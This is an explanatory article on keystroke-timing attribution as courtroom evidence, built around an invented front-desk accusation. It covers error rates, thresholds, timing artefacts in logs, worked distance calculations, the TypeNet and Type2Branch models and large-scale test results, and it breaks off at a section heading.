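# Keystroke-based attribution as forensic evidence: error rates, validation and weight in court

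## What keystroke attribution is and what it can be asked to prove

Keystroke-based attribution helps an examiner judge who typed a particular piece of text. The examiner compares the timing of key presses in the disputed typing (the questioned sample) with the timing in reference samples from a known person. The method uses keystroke dynamics, the timing pattern of a person's key presses and releases, as distinct from the words typed. Computer scientists have studied that pattern since the 1970s, mostly to make logins more secure.

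Suppose an office has one computer at its front desk. One evening, someone uses it to send a client a message accusing the manager of theft. The message comes from the bookkeeper's account, but she denies typing it and says the session was still open when she went home. Four colleagues could have used the computer after she left.

In *Commonwealth v. Purdy* (2011), a Massachusetts hairstylist facing prostitution-related charges denied writing e-mails that police had found on a computer in the salon. According to the ruling on Justia, he had told a detective that the computer was his and had given its passwords from memory. One e-mail contained his picture, and another accurately described him and the salon's unusual mix of services. The court accepted the e-mails as his. The circumstantial case was strong, but none of this evidence directly recorded who typed them.

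### Four claims inside one accusation

"The bookkeeper sent it" contains four claims, and people often run them together:

1. Her account acted.
2. The front-desk computer was the device used.
3. She typed the message.
4. She composed the words.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Someone with her password could have used the account from another machine. A colleague could have typed in the session she left open. She could have typed the message herself while the manager's rival dictated it.

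Ordinary digital evidence is best at the first two. Gupta writes in *User Attribution in Digital Forensics Through Modeling Keystroke and Mouse Usage Data* that it typically identifies the account logged in at the time of an offence. Investigators must then connect that account to a person, which Gupta notes is hard when several people share the computer or an intruder has compromised it. A Massachusetts ruling on FindLaw quotes the earlier *Purdy* decision for the rule that a defendant's name on an account is not enough on its own to show that the defendant wrote or sent a message.

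Keystroke timing bears only on the third claim. It can't test the fourth, because a person who copies out someone else's words still types in their own rhythm. Condrey (2026) makes this point about text from language models in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, arguing that typing signals can show that a human typed the text but not that the human originated it.

The third claim is not always the one that matters legally. The Massachusetts model jury instruction *Authentication of Digital Evidence* (2021) offers separate wordings for a person who authored, created or transmitted a communication, and each also covers a person who caused someone else to do it. A man who orders his assistant to type a threat would be covered, although he typed nothing himself. A keystroke match to the assistant would be correct but would provide no evidence about the man who gave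 the order.

Two other kinds of evidence are easy to confuse with keystroke timing. The first is writing style, which covers vocabulary, spelling, punctuation and phrasing. It survives in the finished message and is mainly evidence of who composed the words. The second is the content that a keylogger, a program or device that records key presses, captures. This may include deleted drafts or a password that only one person knew, and either could be powerful evidence without any analysis of rhythm. Timing analysis needs the moment of each key event, which the delivered message does not record. If nothing on the computer logged the timing that evening, there is nothing to compare.

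The two basic measurements from a keystroke log are hold time, the interval between pressing a key and releasing it, and flight time, the interval between one key and the next, measured here from press to press. Killourhy (2012), in *A Scientific Understanding of Keystroke Dynamics*, gives a small demonstration in which three people each typed the same ten-character password 50 times. A plot of how long they held the "t" against the gap between pressing "5" and pressing "R" put the three typists in separate regions. When Killourhy plotted the hold times of the full stop and the "n" instead, two of the three overlapped substantially. Whether the typists looked distinct therefore depended on which intervals he chose. This is a reason for caution about claims like that of CREST, a British security research centre, that typing behaviour can be as uniquely identifiable as handwriting or a signature.

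### From the telegraph to the logged-in session

The idea of identifying people by their keying rhythm is older than the computer. Telegraph operators had recognisable rhythms, which Bryan and Harter studied in the 1890s as part of research into how operators acquire skill. In the Second World War, British listeners who could not read encrypted German Morse learned to tell the senders apart by their "fist", the personal rhythm of their dots and dashes, as Science News recounts. The National Archives' catalogue entry for a 1941–42 naval intelligence file, *Use of RFP, R/E and TINA to gain information against enemy vessels*, explains the code name TINA as identifying Morse operators by their operating characteristics. Killourhy writes only that this was "allegedly quite useful".

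Signals analysts also separated an operator's rhythm, or fist, from choice of words. In *Chatter Patterns*, a declassified American article, Stoffel looked at which procedure signals an operator habitually chose, such as the exchange before starting a message. In his worked example, one station keeps to its routine all day, while the other drops its routine between the first schedule and the second. Stoffel thought that either a new operator had come on duty or the habit had never been strong enough to rely on. Similarly, when an examiner finds that two typing samples differ, they may come from different people or from one person who typed differently each time.

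Work on computer keyboards began in 1975, when Spillane suggested in an IBM technical bulletin that typing rhythm might identify a user. The bulletin reported no tests. Two years later, Forsen and colleagues had a small group type their own and each other's names, and found that people typed their own names measurably differently from how others typed them. The best-known early experiment is RAND's *Authentication by keystroke timing* (1980), by Gaines and colleagues. Seven typists copied three pages of words and sentences, then did so again months later, and the resulting statistical test told all seven apart without error. Gaines and colleagues subtitled the report "some preliminary results" and said that more work was needed because they had tested so few people and the test required so much typing.

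Most of the work that followed was about logins. Joyce and Gupta's *Identity authentication based on keystroke latencies* (1990) treated the delays between keystrokes as a digital counterpart of the handwritten signature. The appeal was that a thief with a stolen password would still have to type it in the owner's rhythm. But a check at login cannot detect that somebody else has taken over the keyboard afterwards, as Shanmugapriya and Padmavathi's *A Survey of Biometric keystroke Dynamics* (2009) points out. Other researchers therefore compared the typing with the user's profile throughout the session.

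Session monitoring addresses situations like an open session at a front desk, and the forensic use developed alongside it. Data Privacy Lab (2007), summarising the research of Roy Maxion, who supervised Killourhy's thesis, described the goal as determining who was really using a computer, even under another person's login. Some forensic proposals have still relied on login data. In *User Attribution Based on Keystroke Dynamics in Digital Forensic Readiness Process*, Mohlala, Ikuesan and Venter offered keystroke patterns as "complementary" digital evidence and attributed nearly every sample correctly. According to Shadman, Wahab and colleagues (2023), in *Keystroke Dynamics*, the data in that study came from 42 people who each typed a fixed password 51 times, whereas nobody typed the theft accusation repeatedly.

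### What the comparison asks, and of what text

An examiner can use the front-desk recording for verification or identification. Verification is a one-to-one comparison to test whether the bookkeeper did the typing. Identification is a one-to-many search to determine which of the five people with access did it.

An identification search that simply returns the most similar person will name someone even if the true typist, such as a visitor, is not among the candidates. Shanmugapriya and Padmavathi describe the usual remedy, a minimum similarity below which the system names no one. Even then, the reliability of the answer depends on the list of candidates, which the investigator has to draw up.

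The kind of text matters too. Fixed text is the same string each time, such as a password. Transcribed text is varied sentences copied from a source, as the RAND typists did. Free text is a person's own words, composed at the keyboard. The literature often uses only two categories, fixed and free, as *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026) does, and papers differ over where copying belongs. This section treats copying separately because someone composing an angry message stops to think and goes back to change things, which someone copying a page mostly does not do. The message in the front-desk case is probably free text, though somebody may have copied it from a draft. Results obtained on passwords do not automatically apply to it.

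### The threshold and its two errors

A keystroke system produces a similarity score, which measures how alike two typing samples are. The score does not identify the typist, and it is not the probability that one person typed both samples. To turn the score into an answer, someone has to choose a threshold above which the system reports a match.

The system can wrongly match samples from different people, which is a false match, or fail to match samples from the same person, which is a false non-match. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person comparisons that end in a match, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person comparisons that end in a non-match. Many papers call these the false-accept and false-reject rates.

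In an invented test, ten comparisons between typing samples from the same person score 92, 88, 85, 83, 82, 74, 69, 63, 56 and 44. Ten comparisons between samples from different people score 71, 64, 58, 52, 47, 41, 36, 30, 22 and 15. The scores overlap, so any threshold would misclassify at least one comparison.

| Threshold | False matches (of 10) | FMR | False non-matches (of 10) | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
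| 40 | 6 | 60% | 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 4 | 40% | 1 | 10% |
| 60 | 2 | 20% | 2 | 20% |
| 70 | 1 | 10% | 4 | 40% |
| 80 | 0 | 0% | 5 | 50% |

Raising the threshold removes false matches and adds false non-matches. At a threshold of 60, both rates are 20%, and this shared value is called the equal error rate (EER). Researchers like the EER because it summarizes a system's performance in one number, but it doesn't determine where the threshold should be set.

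Now suppose the accusation scores 66 against the bookkeeper's reference samples. She is a match if the threshold is 60 but not if it is 70, even though her typing and the recording are the same. An expert who reports only "match" has left out the choice of threshold that determined the result.

Killourhy's central argument is that a classifier (the program that decides who typed a sample) has many error rates, which depend on the typists, the task, the keyboard and many other factors. One neural network wrongly rejected genuine users 1% of the time in its first evaluation, but 86% of the time when Killourhy and Maxion rebuilt and retested it.

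### What each error does in a case

In the front-desk dispute, a false match would attribute the message to the bookkeeper when she had gone home and a colleague typed it. A false non-match would support her denial even though she typed the message.

A false non-match can also hurt someone who is telling the truth. Suppose a colleague truthfully says he was typing a report at that desk all evening. If his typing fails to match his reference samples, his alibi starts to look false. In a small pool, clearing one person also shifts suspicion onto the others, so an error that helps the bookkeeper may harm the person at the next desk.

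Security terms for errors can mislead lawyers. Killourhy calls the rejection of a genuine user a "false alarm" and the acceptance of an impostor a "miss", which makes sense for a system designed to detect intruders. In an accusation, however, a match is the incriminating result, so the error that implicates an innocent suspect is a "miss". A lawyer who reads that a system has a very low false-alarm rate might wrongly conclude that it rarely implicates innocent people, when the rate measures how often it fails to recognise the right person.

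### Why a login can live with errors that an accusation cannot

Login designers know that their systems make both mistakes, and they design for them. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, count keystroke patterns as biometrics and allow a biometric only alongside a physical authenticator the user has. The system must always offer a non-biometric alternative and produce no more than 1 false match in 10,000. It should also keep false non-matches under 5%.

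A 5% false non-match rate does little harm at a login, because the user can simply type again. If the attempts were independent, two failures in a row would happen about once in 400 tries, and the user could still log in another way. Designers therefore usually set the threshold to keep false matches low and tolerate the false rejections. *A Review of Several Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (2025) likewise gives more weight to false accepts, because its use case is detecting intruders. In Joyce and Gupta's trial with 33 users, the system accepted impostors 0.25% of the time and rejected genuine users 16.36% of the time, according to Shanmugapriya and Padmavathi's table. That rejection rate is an annoyance at a login, but an investigator who used the same setting to rule people out would clear the real typist about one time in six.

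The questioned message was typed only once, so the examiner can collect more reference samples but not a second questioned sample. At a login, a false match does harm only if the impostor also has the physical authenticator. At the front desk, the session was already open and all five people could reach the keyboard, so the keystroke comparison would have to tell them apart without that safeguard.

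NIST's 1 in 10,000 figure also applies only to zero-effort impostors, meaning test subjects who don't try to imitate the typist they are compared with. One reason NIST gives for limiting biometrics at login is that the figure doesn't account for active impersonation. Someone who wants the bookkeeper to take the blame may well try to imitate the bookkeeper's typing.

An organisation that runs a login chooses its own threshold, sees the resulting complaints and break-ins, and can adjust it. In a prosecution, a false match harms a defendant who had no say in the threshold. Where a message is essential to proving an element of the offence, the Massachusetts instruction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant authored, created or transmitted it, or caused someone else to. A threshold chosen to keep intruders out of a network was not set to meet that standard. A report of a "match"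 also does not give the court the figure it needs, the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the score of 66 would be if the bookkeeper typed the message than if one of the other four did.

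## How key presses become a similarity score

The bookkeeper's score of 66 came from an invented example. In a real case, software records key events and their times, the examiner turns those times into intervals, and a program compares the intervals with the reference samples. A fault or a choice at any of these steps can change the score even if the typing stays the same.

### Where the timings come from

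The message itself keeps no timings, so a program must have recorded each press and release as it happened. Acien, Morales and colleagues (2021) point out in *TypeNet* that a script in a web page can collect these times without any special permission from the user. If the theft accusation was sent through a webmail site that collects typing data to detect fraud, the timings may be on the provider's servers.

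Keyloggers can record typing in every application, as can some endpoint monitoring software that employers install to detect misuse. *Fast Free-text Authentication via Instance-based Keystroke Dynamics* (Ayotte, Banavar and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers at Clarkson University ran a keylogger in the background of 103 people's computers and collected over 12.9 million keystrokes. Participants could switch the logger off for a while to protect private information, so the record has gaps, and in a dispute a gap might cover the typing in question. Exam software may log typing too, though perhaps only inside its own answer box.

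A log that records key presses but not releases is only partly useful, because calculating a hold time requires both. A well-known free-text collection that Gunetti and Picardi published in 2005 has this limitation.

An ordinary disk image, which is a copy of everything on a computer's storage, usually holds no keystroke timings, because the operating system normally passes key events to the application without keeping a history of them. An examiner might occasionally find a keylogger's output file. An editor's revision history can show roughly when passages appeared, but it rarely shows when each key was pressed and released.

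### What distorts the recorded times

The logged time of a key press is later than the press itself, and the delay varies. A keyboard checks its keys at intervals, so if it checks every 8 milliseconds, it can take up to 8 milliseconds to report a press. The operating system then processes the report on a separate schedule, which can add to the delay.

This second delay can make a log look more precise than it is. Monaco (2016), in *Robust Keystroke Biometric Anomaly Detection*, examined competition recordings of 300 people typing their names. The log gave times to the millisecond, so the gaps between presses should have varied smoothly, but they bunched at regular intervals. From this pattern, Monaco estimated that the recorded times actually advanced in steps of 46.4 milliseconds. Data from a Java program on Windows bunched every 15.6 milliseconds, which matched the default Windows timer.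 An examiner can run the same check on a questioned log without access to the original computer, provided the log is long enough.

If someone holds a key for 90 milliseconds, a clock with 15.6-millisecond steps will record either 78 or 93.6 milliseconds, depending on where in the clock's cycle the press fell. A clock with 46.4-millisecond steps will record either 46.4 or 92.8. Errors of that size can easily exceed the difference between two people's hold times. Killourhy and Maxion (2008) studied this problem in *The Effect of Clock Resolution on Keystroke Dynamics*, which Monaco cites as linking coarser timestamps to higher equal error rates. They made their own password recordings with customised hardware accurate to within 0.2 milliseconds.

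Browsers also deliberately reduce the precision of their clocks, because precise timers help attackers steal data from a computer's memory. W3C's *High Resolution Time* (2021), the web standard for these clocks, sets steps of at least 100 microseconds, or 5 microseconds for pages isolated from other sites' content. Chrome has followed this rule since version 91, according to Chrome for Developers' *Aligning timers with cross origin isolation restrictions*. Some browsers use coarser steps, such as the privacy-focused Tor Browser, whose steps are 16.667 milliseconds.

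In *You Are as You Type*, Dehling, Koch and colleagues tested whether the rounding of key times by browsers affects comparisons. They took public recordings of 51 people typing a password and 28 people writing freely, replayed them as key events in six browsers, and ran standard comparison methods on the times the browsers recorded. One of the best password methods had an equal error rate of 10% on the original times. The rate stayed at 10% in every browser with default settings except Tor, where it was 10% or 11%. Rounding to a tenth of a millisecond is therefore a poor reason for an expert to challenge a comparison.

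The clock the script used can matter more. The W3C clock only runs forward, and adjustments to the computer's date and time do not affect it. The older function Date.now() follows the computer's ordinary clock, which a user or an automatic update can change. If that clock jumps back 50 milliseconds in the middle of a word, one measured interval will be 50 milliseconds too short and may be negative.

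Network delay affects the recorded timings when a remote machine timestamps each key press on arrival. Dehling and colleagues sent key presses one at a time from Germany to servers in Germany and the United States. Round-trip times to the American server had a standard deviation of 58 milliseconds over one type of connection. Yet the program attributed only 2.14% of the texts to the wrong person using the arrival times, compared with 2.86% using the original times. But the texts were several hundred characters long, so delays could average out over many intervals, and the program only had to choose the closest of 28 people. A remote desktop session, in which someone types on one computer to control another, may hold keystrokes back and deliver them in bursts. The experiment does not justify trusting the timings of a two-line message that reached the front-desk computer through such a session.

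Autocorrect and pasting cause a different problem, because they add characters that nobody typed. A pasted paragraph may appear in the log as only a keyboard shortcut, or not at all if the person used the mouse. If half of the accusation was pasted, the timing evidence covers only the other half. Ordinary corrections also make the log differ from the text. Monaco gives the example of pressing G, Backspace and T, which leaves the same letter on the screen as pressing T alone.

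### Showing that the log is complete and unaltered

The examiner should start from the raw events (which key, press or release, and when) rather than from intervals someone else calculated. Nearly every press should have a matching release. Replaying the events in order should reproduce the message. Where it doesn't, the examiner needs evidence of a paste, an automatic correction or an edit with the mouse.

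The format of the log affects what tampering would look like. The competition data that Monaco used recorded each event's time as the interval since the previous event. If somebody deletes consecutive rows from such a log, the remaining rows look like continuous typing. In a log with clock times, the same deletion leaves a gap, although a gap can also mean that the typist paused.

Other records help to establish what the log covers:

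- the recording program's name, version and settings, including which clock it used
- its own record of when it started, stopped and paused
- the keyboard, layout, operating system and browser in use
- a list of everyone who could open or change the file, from the evening of the message until the examiner received it

A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and any change to the file changes the string. If the investigator calculates a hash when collecting the file, anyone can later confirm that the file has not changed since. But the hash is no evidence of what happened to the file before collection, and a perfectly preserved log may still contain keystrokes that software injected.

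The examiner can also test the recorder. Dehling and colleagues sent each browser 1,000 presses of one key at intervals of 100 milliseconds. The recorded intervals stayed within a 2-millisecond range in every browser except Tor, which recorded them as roughly 83, 100 or 117 milliseconds. The same test on the front-desk computer would measure its timing error, as long as nobody has replaced or updated the computer in the meantime.

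### From timestamps to features

A feature is a measurement that the comparison uses. The two basic ones come from simple subtraction, which González, Stragapede and colleagues (2024), in *Type2Branch*, write for the *i*th key as:

hold time*ᵢ* = release*ᵢ* − press*ᵢ*

flight time*ᵢ* = press*ᵢ* − press*ᵢ*₋₁

Suppose the accusation contains the word "cash" and the log shows these times, in milliseconds from the first press:

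| Key | Pressed | Released | Hold time | Flight time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | 95 | 95 | – |
| a | 140 | 250 | 110 | 140 |
| s | 240 | 330 | 90 | 100 |
| h | 400 | 480 | 80 | 160 |

The typist pressed "s" 10 milliseconds before letting go of "a". That is a normal overlap and not an error in the log.

Researchers measure flight time in different ways. Lau and Maxion (2014), in *Clusters and Markers for Keystroke Typing Rhythms*, measure from the release of one key to the press of the next, which gives 45, −10 and 70 milliseconds for "cash". Killourhy found that hold times together with these release-to-press gaps were the best combination of features, reducing error rates by more than half. The gaps can be calculated from the table, since the press-to-press time of 140 milliseconds minus the 95-millisecond hold on "c" is 45. But a distance calculated from them will differ from one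 calculated from press-to-press times, so a report that gives only "flight time" omits the definition another examiner would need.

In free text, the reference samples may not contain the word "cash". The examiner can instead look for the same letter pairs in other words, such as "call", "last" and "should". A short message will contain few of the 676 possible pairs of English letters. Ayotte and colleagues include a pair in a person's profile only if it occurs at least four times in the reference typing. They also discard intervals outside a set range, so that a pause for thought does not count as a slow keystroke.

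Cleaning decisions like these can matter more than the choice of comparison method. In the name-typing competition, some people used Shift for capitals on one occasion and Caps Lock or neither on another. The sequence of keys differed in 12.6% of comparisons between two reference samples from the same person. Monaco wrote a program that matched up corresponding keys, limited the influence of extreme values and made different people's scores comparable. A simple distance calculation had the lowest error of Monaco's fifteen systems, some of which used neural networks, and Monaco credited much of the improvement to how the data was prepared. An examiner should make these decisions before seeing which side they favour.

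### A distance worked by hand

The Manhattan distance adds up the differences between two sets of measurements, ignoring whether each is positive or negative. The scaled version first divides each difference by how much the person's own typing usually varies. A difference of 30 milliseconds counts for more in someone who is very regular than in someone who is not. Ayotte and colleagues use an average, so that messages of different lengths are easier to compare:

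D = (1/N) × Σ |*xᵢ* − *μᵢ*| / *σᵢ*

Here N is the number of features that the questioned and reference samples share, *xᵢ* is a measurement from the questioned sample, and *μᵢ* and *σᵢ* are the mean and standard deviation of that measurement in the reference samples. The standard deviation measures how widely the values spread around the mean. The next table applies the formula to "cash", with invented profiles for the bookkeeper and one of her colleagues.

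| Feature | Questioned (ms) | Bookkeeper: mean (SD) | Scaled difference | Colleague: mean (SD) | Scaled difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold c | 95 | 90 (10) | 0.5 | 115 (40) | 0.5 |
| Hold a | 110 | 104 (12) | 0.5 | 130 (40) | 0.5 |
| Hold s | 90 | 98 (8) | 1.0 | 110 (40) | 0.5 |
| Hold h | 80 | 86 (12) | 0.5 | 100 (40) | 0.5 |
| Flight c–a | 140 | 170 (20) | 1.5 | 200 (60) | 1.0 |
| Flight a–s | 100 | 125 (25) | 1.0 | 160 (60) | 1.0 |
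| Flight s–h | 160 | 220 (30) | 2.0 | 220 (60) | 1.0 |
| Total | | | 7.0 | | 5.0 |

Dividing by seven gives a distance of 1.0 for the bookkeeper and 0.71 for the colleague. A smaller distance means the samples are more alike, so on this word the colleague is the better match.

That result should make the examiner uneasy, because in plain milliseconds the questioned typing differs from the bookkeeper's averages by a total of 140 and from the colleague's by 260. The colleague scores as closer only because their typing is so irregular that almost anything falls within its usual range. The scaling is still sensible, since without it the three flight times would supply 115 of the bookkeeper's 140 milliseconds and the hold times would count for little. But it can make an erratic typist look like a match for other people's typing. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke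 Dynamics* mentions a method that uses a person's variability to predict how much their profile will contribute to false matches. In the same study, the variability figure comes from a wider group of typists when someone has too few reference samples for a reliable estimate, and this choice also changes the score.

The worked example also helps to explain when a coarse clock seriously distorts the score. If the front-desk recorder had 15.6-millisecond steps, it might log the 90-millisecond hold on "s" as 78. That single rounding would raise the bookkeeper's scaled difference for the key from 1.0 to 2.5, and her overall distance from 1.0 to 1.21. The standard deviation of 8 milliseconds came from more precise reference recordings, so it does not include the coarser clock's error.

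Dehling and colleagues found this effect on a large scale when they used a Firefox privacy setting to coarsen the times. When the password references had precise times and the test typing was rounded to extreme steps of 200 milliseconds, the equal error rate reached 77% for the scaled Manhattan distance, far above the 50% expected from guessing, and 46% for the unscaled distance. When both sets of typing had the same coarse times, error rates rose by no more than about 10 percentage points. The examiner should therefore collect reference samples with the same recorder and settings as the questioned sample, or at least round the precise times to match the coarse ones.

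In their free-text tests, coarse timing mostly caused the method to reject genuine typists. False non-matches rose from about 7% to 32% when both samples were timed in 200-millisecond steps, while false matches stayed below 0.3%. With that method, poor timing would be more likely to wrongly clear the bookkeeper than to wrongly incriminate her. The tests covered only 28 people and one algorithm, which makes an extra check before it accepts a match, so other systems may fail differently.

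### TypeNet and learned comparisons

For a distance calculation, a person has to choose the features and the formula. From the late 2010s, researchers increasingly trained neural networks to learn useful patterns from the typing data instead. TypeNet, from Acien and colleagues, was the turning point because it worked with little typing from each person and in tests on up to 100,000 people. Their main comparison used five reference samples of 50 keystrokes each, or 250 in all, whereas related methods had needed more than 10,000.

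TypeNet takes five numbers for each keystroke: a code for the key, the hold time, and three intervals between neighbouring keys (release to press, press to press, and release to release). It cuts or pads each sample to a fixed length and passes it to a recurrent neural network, which processes the keystrokes in order and carries information forward from earlier ones. The same interval between keys can therefore affect the network's output differently after a burst of fast typing than after a pause.

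After the last keystroke, the network outputs 128 numbers, called an embedding, which are the coordinates of a point in 128-dimensional space. Training adjusts the network's 200,458 internal values so that samples from the same person lie close together and samples from different people lie far apart.

The best version of TypeNet does this with a triplet loss. Each training example has three typing samples: an anchor, a positive sample from the same person and a negative sample from somebody else. If *d* is the straight-line distance between two embeddings, the loss is:

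L = max{0, *d*²(anchor, positive) − *d*²(anchor, negative) + α}

The margin α is how much larger the squared distance to another person's sample must be than the squared distance to the same person's sample. Acien and colleagues set it at 1.5. Suppose the squared distance is 0.4 to the same person's sample and 1.2 to the other person's. The loss is 0.4 − 1.2 + 1.5 = 0.7, so training changes the network to bring the matching pair together or push the other sample away. If the squared distance to the other person's sample were 2.5, the sum would be negative, so the loss would be zero and the example would no longer change the network.

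Acien and colleagues trained the desktop version on 68,000 people and tested it on others. The network can therefore compare people who were not in its training data, so an examiner does not need to retrain it on the bookkeeper. It converts the questioned sample and each of her reference samples into embeddings. The score is the average distance from the questioned embedding to the reference embeddings. If the distances to five reference samples were 0.9, 1.1, 0.8, 1.3 and 0.9, the score would be 1.0. The bookkeeper also scored 1.0 in the hand calculation, but the two numbers are unrelated.

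The training data came from people who memorised English sentences and then typed them. Acien and colleagues call this free text, but González and colleagues call it transcribed text.

### What Type2Branch changed

Like TypeNet, Type2Branch, from González and colleagues, measures distances between embeddings. It achieved the lowest error rates in a large public competition. It differs from TypeNet in its input, its network architecture and the way training arranges people's typing samples in the embedding space.

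Some timing patterns do little to identify a typist because almost everyone shares them. For example, most typists may type a certain letter pair quickly because of where the keys are. Type2Branch allows for this by estimating how the general population would have typed the same keys. For each keystroke, a program looks for similar short sequences in the training data, works out the range of timings people produced there and draws a synthetic timing from that range. The network receives the real hold and flight times along with the differences between the real and synthetic times. If the synthetic hold for the "a" in "cash" were 95 milliseconds, the typist's 110 would give a difference of +15. González and colleagues call these differences synthetic features, although the questioned typing itself is real. Because the program draws from a range, an examiner should save the drawn values so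 that others can reproduce the score exactly.

Type2Branch is named for the two parallel branches in its network. González and colleagues reason that typing combines a partly conscious decision about what to write with an unconscious movement of the fingers. They expected a recurrent branch to capture how the decision unfolds over time. This branch reads the sample forwards and backwards, so later keys can affect how it processes the current one. A convolutional branch, which looks for patterns in short runs of keystrokes, should pick up common sequences. The network then combines the two branches' outputs into an embedding of 64 numbers.

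They tested this design by removing parts from a smaller version of the network. Without the convolutional branch, the error rate rose by 5.7% relative to the full version, and without the recurrent branch it rose by 20.4%. Both branches help, but this is weak evidence for the theory about conscious and unconscious processes, since two different networks might complement each other for other reasons.

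Of the training components tested, a new loss function called Set2set produced the largest gain. It addresses the problem that some people type less consistently than others. Even in an embedding space, one person's samples may form a tight cluster and another's a loose one, so a single threshold will be too strict for some people and too lenient for others. Triplet loss does not correct this directly, because it only measures whether one sample is closer than another to a reference sample.

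Set2set works with many people at once, 40 in the published training, with 15 samples each. For every pair of people, it adds up triplet comparisons between their samples, which pushes the two clusters apart. It then adds a penalty for clusters of unequal size:

penalty = (1/K) × Σ |*rₖ*/R − 1|

K is the number of people, *rₖ* is the average radius of one person's cluster and R is the average of those radii. If three people had clusters with radii of 1, 2 and 3, R would be 2 and the penalty would be (0.5 + 0 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.33. Equal radii would give zero. González and colleagues multiply the penalty by only 0.05, because weighting it too heavily makes the network worse at separating people. As training goes on, they also include more people whose clusters lie close together, which makes the comparisons harder.

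In an illustration with 20 people, the variance in cluster size was 0.87 with Set2set and 1.8 with triplet loss. Set2set's lower variance reduces the unfairness of a single threshold but does not remove it. The bookkeeper's cluster could still be unusually loose, so the examiner should check how widely its reference samples are spread before interpreting a distance from them.

### What the score means and how far an expert can explain it

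For both TypeNet and Type2Branch, a lower number means more similar typing, the reverse of the front-desk example, where 66 had to exceed a threshold. Some systems negate the distance so that a higher number means more similar typing. Anyone reporting a score must therefore state whether higher or lower means more similar.

A distance measures how far one sample lies from a set of others, as calculated by a particular program. Ayotte and colleagues write that such a score represents how likely it is that the sample came from the authorised user, but neither a distance nor any other similarity score is a probability, and the formula contains no information about the other people who could have used the keyboard. A score is informative only when the examiner knows what scores the same system produces for matching and non-matching typists under similar conditions.

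Scores from different systems are not comparable, and neither are embeddings from two training runs of the same system. Training begins from random values, so two runs can arrange the space differently. To account for this, *Template Ageing* trained each deep model three times on the same data and averaged the scores. In its TypeNet-style model, this randomness accounted for 58% of the variation in performance between groups of test subjects, compared with 19% for a newer type of network. An expert who uses a deep model should preserve the exact trained version, because retraining it from the published method could change the bookkeeper's score.

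The scaled Manhattan distance is much easier to examine in court. The expert can show that the flight from "s" to "h" contributed 2.0 of the bookkeeper's total of 7.0, and opposing counsel can ask how many times that pair occurred in her reference samples. Another expert can repeat the calculation with a calculator. Dehling and colleagues rewrote Killourhy and Maxion's published program in another programming language and got the same results.

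Some methods that learn from data can also be explained in this way. Lau and Maxion used one to look for typing groups that might let investigators rule out suspects, much as blood types do. It multiplies each named interval by a weight and adds up the results. It sets the weights of unimportant features to zero, which leaves fewer for an expert to explain. A large weight doesn't necessarily mean a feature is important, because hold times are often much shorter than the gaps between keys and need larger weights to have the same influence. Lau and Maxion therefore adjust the weights for how much each feature varies. Their method also converts the total into the probability that someone belongs to a group of typists, not the probability that they wrote a message.

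An expert can also explain a good deal about a deep model, including its inputs, the people in its training data, its loss function and the final distance calculation. González and colleagues have published their code, so another laboratory can examine how the system works. But the expert usually cannot trace the bookkeeper's score to particular habits, such as a long hold on "a", because none of the 64 coordinates stands for a habit that anyone could name. The expert could test how sensitive the score is to that hold time by changing it and rerunning the program, but the effect might be quite different in another word.

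González and colleagues removed a branch and measured the average error. This gives evidence of how the design performs over many people, but not of why two particular samples came out close together. The distance method can give a court reasons for an individual result, but the deep model mostly cannot.

A result can be misleading even when every step behind it is visible, as with the colleague's 0.71. A more complicated model is not necessarily more accurate either. In *Template Ageing*, the TypeNet-style network was the least accurate of the four methods, behind the scaled Manhattan distance, though it was trained on only about 51 people at a time and with little tuning. An expert needs test results from typing like the questioned message, whether they choose the deep model for accuracy or the distance method for transparency.

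## False matches and false non-matches in the largest tests

The largest public test of keystroke comparison is the Keystroke Verification Challenge, or KVC-onGoing, in which Type2Branch had the lowest error rates. In *KVC-onGoing*, Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) compared eight teams' systems on typing from 15,000 people at desktop keyboards and 5,000 on phones. Most earlier studies had tested no more than a few hundred people.

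The typing data came from an online test that researchers at Aalto University in Finland ran with a company that offers typing courses. Volunteers memorised and then typed English sentences, one at a time, drawn at random from a set of 1,525. The competition used only volunteers who had completed 15 sentences. A typical sample has about 50 characters, roughly the length of "I saw the manager take cash from the till on Friday."

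For each person in the test, five of the 15 samples serve as references and the other ten as questioned samples. The system compares each questioned sample with all five references and averages the five results into one score, which gives ten same-person scores. It then does the same with 20 samples from other people, which gives 20 different-person scores. Ten of those samples come from people who share that person's sex and age group, and ten from people who differ in both. In total, the desktop test produces 150,000 same-person scores and 300,000 different-person scores.

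The organisers kept the test subjects out of the training data they supplied. One team had already trained its system on the original Aalto collection, which probably included some of the test subjects, so the organisers marked its results with an asterisk.

### What a stricter threshold costs

The table gives the results for Type2Branch at four thresholds.

| False match rate | FNMR, desktop | FNMR, phone |
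|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51% | 0.60% |
| Equal error rate | 3.33% | 3.61% |
| 1% | 11.96% | 17.44% |
| 0.1% | 44.17% | 63.62% |

At the equal error rate, the system wrongly matched about 10,000 of the 300,000 different-person desktop samples, or 1 in 30. It also missed about 5,000 of the 150,000 same-person samples. Tightening the threshold to a 1% false match rate would cut the false matches to 3,000 but raise the misses to about 17,900. At 0.1%, there would be 300 false matches, but the system would miss about 66,300 same-person samples.

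Suppose the bookkeeper's typing behaves like that of an average test subject. If she didn't type the disputed text, she has a 1 in 30 chance of being falsely matched to it at the equal error rate and a 1 in 1,000 chance at the strictest threshold. If she did type it, the test would miss her 44% of the time at the strictest threshold. A match at the strictest threshold is therefore much stronger evidence against her than a match at the equal error rate, but a non-match at that threshold does little to clear her.

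The loosest threshold, with a 10% false match rate, suits shortlisting suspects, which Stragapede and colleagues list among the forensic uses of keystroke comparison. At that threshold, the system would drop the true typist in only about one in 200 cases, but it would also keep about one in ten of the people who did not type the message.

Even at the strictest threshold in the table, the false match rate is ten times what NIST permits for biometric logins, and the false non-match rate is far above NIST's recommended maximum. According to Stragapede and colleagues, nobody had previously reported keystroke results at a false match rate as low as 0.1%, so older papers contain few results to compare with these.

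### Why the equal error rate is the wrong headline

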